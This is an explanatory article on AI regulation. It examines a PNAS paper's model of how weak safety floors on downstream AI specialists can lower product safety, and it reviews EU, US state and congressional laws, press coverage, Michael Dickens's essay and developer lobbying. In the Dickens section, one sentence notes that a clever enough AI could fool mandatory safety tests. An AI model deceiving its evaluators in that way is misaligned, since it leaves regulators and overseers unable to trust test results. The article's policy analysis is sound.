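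Makers of "high-risk" products, including many medical ones, have different duties. Their systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This sets a floor on specialists, but nobody can say yet whether it is a weak one, because "appropriate" has no numerical definition. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed some of these duties to December 2, 2027 and the rest to August 2, 2028.

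The delay means developers have duties before most specialists do. This order is safer in the model, because a weak safety standard for specialists does no harm once developers have to maintain their current level of safety. How far this applies in Europe depends on whether regulators treat the developers' duties as a real minimum. Laufer wants regulators to consider how requirements for one part of the AI supply chain will affect the rest.

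Colorado has repealed and replaced its AI Act, which the PNAS paper cites as an example of a law that distinguishes between builders and users of AI. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 14, 2026, two months before the paper appeared. The act was due to take effect on June 30 and now never will, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry had expected the act to drive companies out of the state.

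Colorado's new law drops the old duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. The remaining provisions mostly cover transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools influence important decisions about them. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado's terms could mislead readers of the PNAS paper. A company that builds hiring software on someone else's AI model would probably be a "developer" under the law, but it is a specialist in the paper's model. A statute can therefore appear to bind both firms in the paper's model when it binds only the specialist and its customers.

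Rules for chatbot operators are the closest match to the kind of rule that is worse than none in the model. States have considered bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment as well as frontier models (ZwillGen, 2025). California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, among other things. If a start-up runs its chatbot on another company's model, that company might do less to prevent such content because the law now requires the start-up to deal with it. But a company that owns both the model and the chatbot has nobody to leave the work to. Whether the law makes a particular operator do more also depends on what it was already doing, and a required protocol is much harder to place on a scale than a number like 0.4.

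Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three congressional proposals, none of them law, that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which could work as a safety floor for developers. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties.

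All three concentrate on developers, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires. But they wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because none would override stronger state laws, and a state could still add a weak minimum for clinical software. Liability protects against that only to the extent that a developer pays for its own model's faults and can't reduce what it owes by letting specialists correct them.

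### How the press reported the finding

Gizmodo covered the paper the day after it came out, under the headline "Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim". The headline leaves out the condition that the rule falls mainly on the specialist. The line below it recommends rules for "everyone in the supply chain", and Yildirim explains in the article that the problem arises when governments regulate downstream companies but not developers.

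The headline and first sentence of the article in PYMNTS, a business news site, also omit the condition. The article's summary of the main finding then attributes the harm to "poorly targeted or insufficiently stringent regulation". The "or" should be "and", because a rule in the model has to be both badly targeted and weak to do harm. A low floor on the developer alone changes nothing, and a high floor on the specialist alone makes the product safer.

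The Russian technology site iXBT also leaves a condition out of its headline but includes it in the summary. The title of Darth Sahara (2026), *Слабые правила безопасности ИИ делают продукты опаснее полного отсутствия правил*, says that weak AI safety rules make products more dangerous than having no rules at all. The summary limits this claim to requirements "only" for those who create the final services.

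Journalists are only partly to blame. The paper's title, "The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation", doesn't mention the specialist. Its abstract refers to "improperly formulated" requirements, but the paper doesn't specify which ones until well into the introduction. The abstract of the first preprint was more explicit.

A different error may matter more. All three outlets give audits as an example of the work that developers cut. Yildirim writes that developers "tend to cut corners" on measures such as third-party audits when governments regulate only downstream companies. That sounds like something researchers have observed, but Laufer and colleagues have no data on what any company cut. Their model uses a single number for the developer's safety and doesn't include audits.

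### Whether it supports having no rules

In the running example, having no rule is better than a floor of 0.4 on the specialist but worse than a floor of 0.5 on the developer. The study therefore doesn't rank regulation in general below doing nothing, though its headline alone might suggest that.

In the model, leaving the market alone would be better if legislatures could pass nothing better than a weak floor on specialists. That is a more serious argument for having no rules, but industry pressure has mostly left laws to which the backfiring result doesn't apply. The NYU Stern center reports that New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. The remaining law is a disclosure law for developers, as is California's SB 53.

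Where a weak floor on specialists already exists, lawmakers could either repeal it or add a floor of 0.25 on the developer, which was the developer's safety level before the specialist floor. Either would bring the product's safety back to 0.5.

The argument also depends on what one believes about markets, because a weak law can backfire only if firms would make a fairly safe product without it, since customers pay for safety. Yildirim describes one camp that opposes strict rules and another that accuses the industry of underselling the risks in pursuit of profit. People in the first camp who trust the market to reward safety have good reason to oppose a modest floor on specialists, since they believe there is safety to lose. People in the second camp who think companies do almost nothing without a law should worry less about this effect and could consistently support such a floor.

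### Dickens on light-touch rules

A month before the PNAS paper appeared, Michael Dickens concluded in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* that weak rules are worth having. He calls rules weak if they are light-touch compared with a ban on superintelligent AI, so they may still require more than companies do now.

Dickens expects weak rules to prevent little harm directly. Mandatory tests have a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem, partly because a clever enough AI could fool them. The rules are mainly useful as preparation. Governments can learn who is able to build advanced systems, and published tests and protected whistleblowers make it more likely that frightening behavior is discovered in time for governments to act.

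Weak rules might also make politicians more willing to pass strong ones, but Dickens admits the evidence is thin. The best study the post cites is a 1983 analysis by Beaman and colleagues of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. The results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. A weak law could instead produce fatigue if politicians think they have dealt with the problem. Campaigning for a weak law also takes time that could go to something stronger, though Dickens points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act weren't competing with other bills.

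The post reviews eight kinds of rule, including export controls on AI chips, incident reporting and security against theft of models. None sets a minimum safety level for a specialist's product, so Dickens and the PNAS paper can both be right. The post does say that a disclosure law could backfire, because requiring companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish may "induce them to publish toothless frameworks". This could happen with only one firm setting its own promises, so Laufer and colleagues' model doesn't include it, but it is a more direct concern about SB 53 than their theorem is.

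If lawmakers set a low minimum safety standard for specialists and raise it over the years, the standard may pass through the range where it is worse than having none. A standard for developers has no such range, so in the model, lawmakers who want to strengthen rules gradually would do better to start with developers.

### What developers lobby for

The model predicts fairly clearly which rules a developer should want. The developer earns most under a strict safety floor on the specialist alone. Suitable floors on both firms also leave it better off than no rule, while a high floor on the developer alone cuts its profit. A floor on the developer at or below its current safety level doesn't reduce its profit for now, but it would lose the chance to cut back on safety later if specialists got a floor too.

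Leading developers have supported laws that bind developers. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes AI companies as divided over SB 53, with Anthropic an early supporter that would have preferred a consistent federal approach. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI called it "one of the strongest" of its kind. The NYU Stern center counts both companies as exceptions to a "fierce tech lobby".

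Most of what these laws require is close to what the companies were already doing, so their support is weaker evidence against the model than it first appears. ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations at Anthropic, said the Illinois bill formalizes several measures that leading labs already follow voluntarily. In the model, a developer that doesn't plan to cut back on such measures has no objection to a rule requiring them, but it has no reason to campaign for one either. The Illinois audits also go beyond what the companies were doing. Something outside the model must explain their enthusiasm. The companies may believe in the rules, want to look responsible, or expect rivals to find the rules harder to meet. The libertarian magazine *Reason* chose the last kind of explanation in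 the title of a 2026 article about Anthropic and OpenAI, *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!*

OpenAI has also proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If that removed only state laws on frontier models, OpenAI would face one rule instead of several similar ones, which almost any company would prefer. If it also removed state rules on uses of AI, OpenAI would give up the kind of rule that, according to the model, can make a developer richer at its customers' expense.

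The distinctive prediction is that AI developers will campaign for strict rules on the companies that build on their models. Developers' positions on SB 53 and SB 315 can't be used to test this prediction, because those laws bind the developers themselves.

Laufer and colleagues cite California's Proposition 22 as support from another industry. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms spent record amounts campaigning for the measure, which gave drivers modest guaranteed benefits but classified them as contractors, not employees. The researchers infer that such rules serve the platforms' interests, which seems right. But Proposition 22 requires the platforms themselves to provide the benefits, so it replaced a heavier duty on the upstream company with a lighter one. Game theory isn't needed to explain why a company would prefer that. Better evidence would come from what AI developers tell legislators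 about rules for their customers, such as the EU's high-risk requirements or the state bills on companion chatbots.
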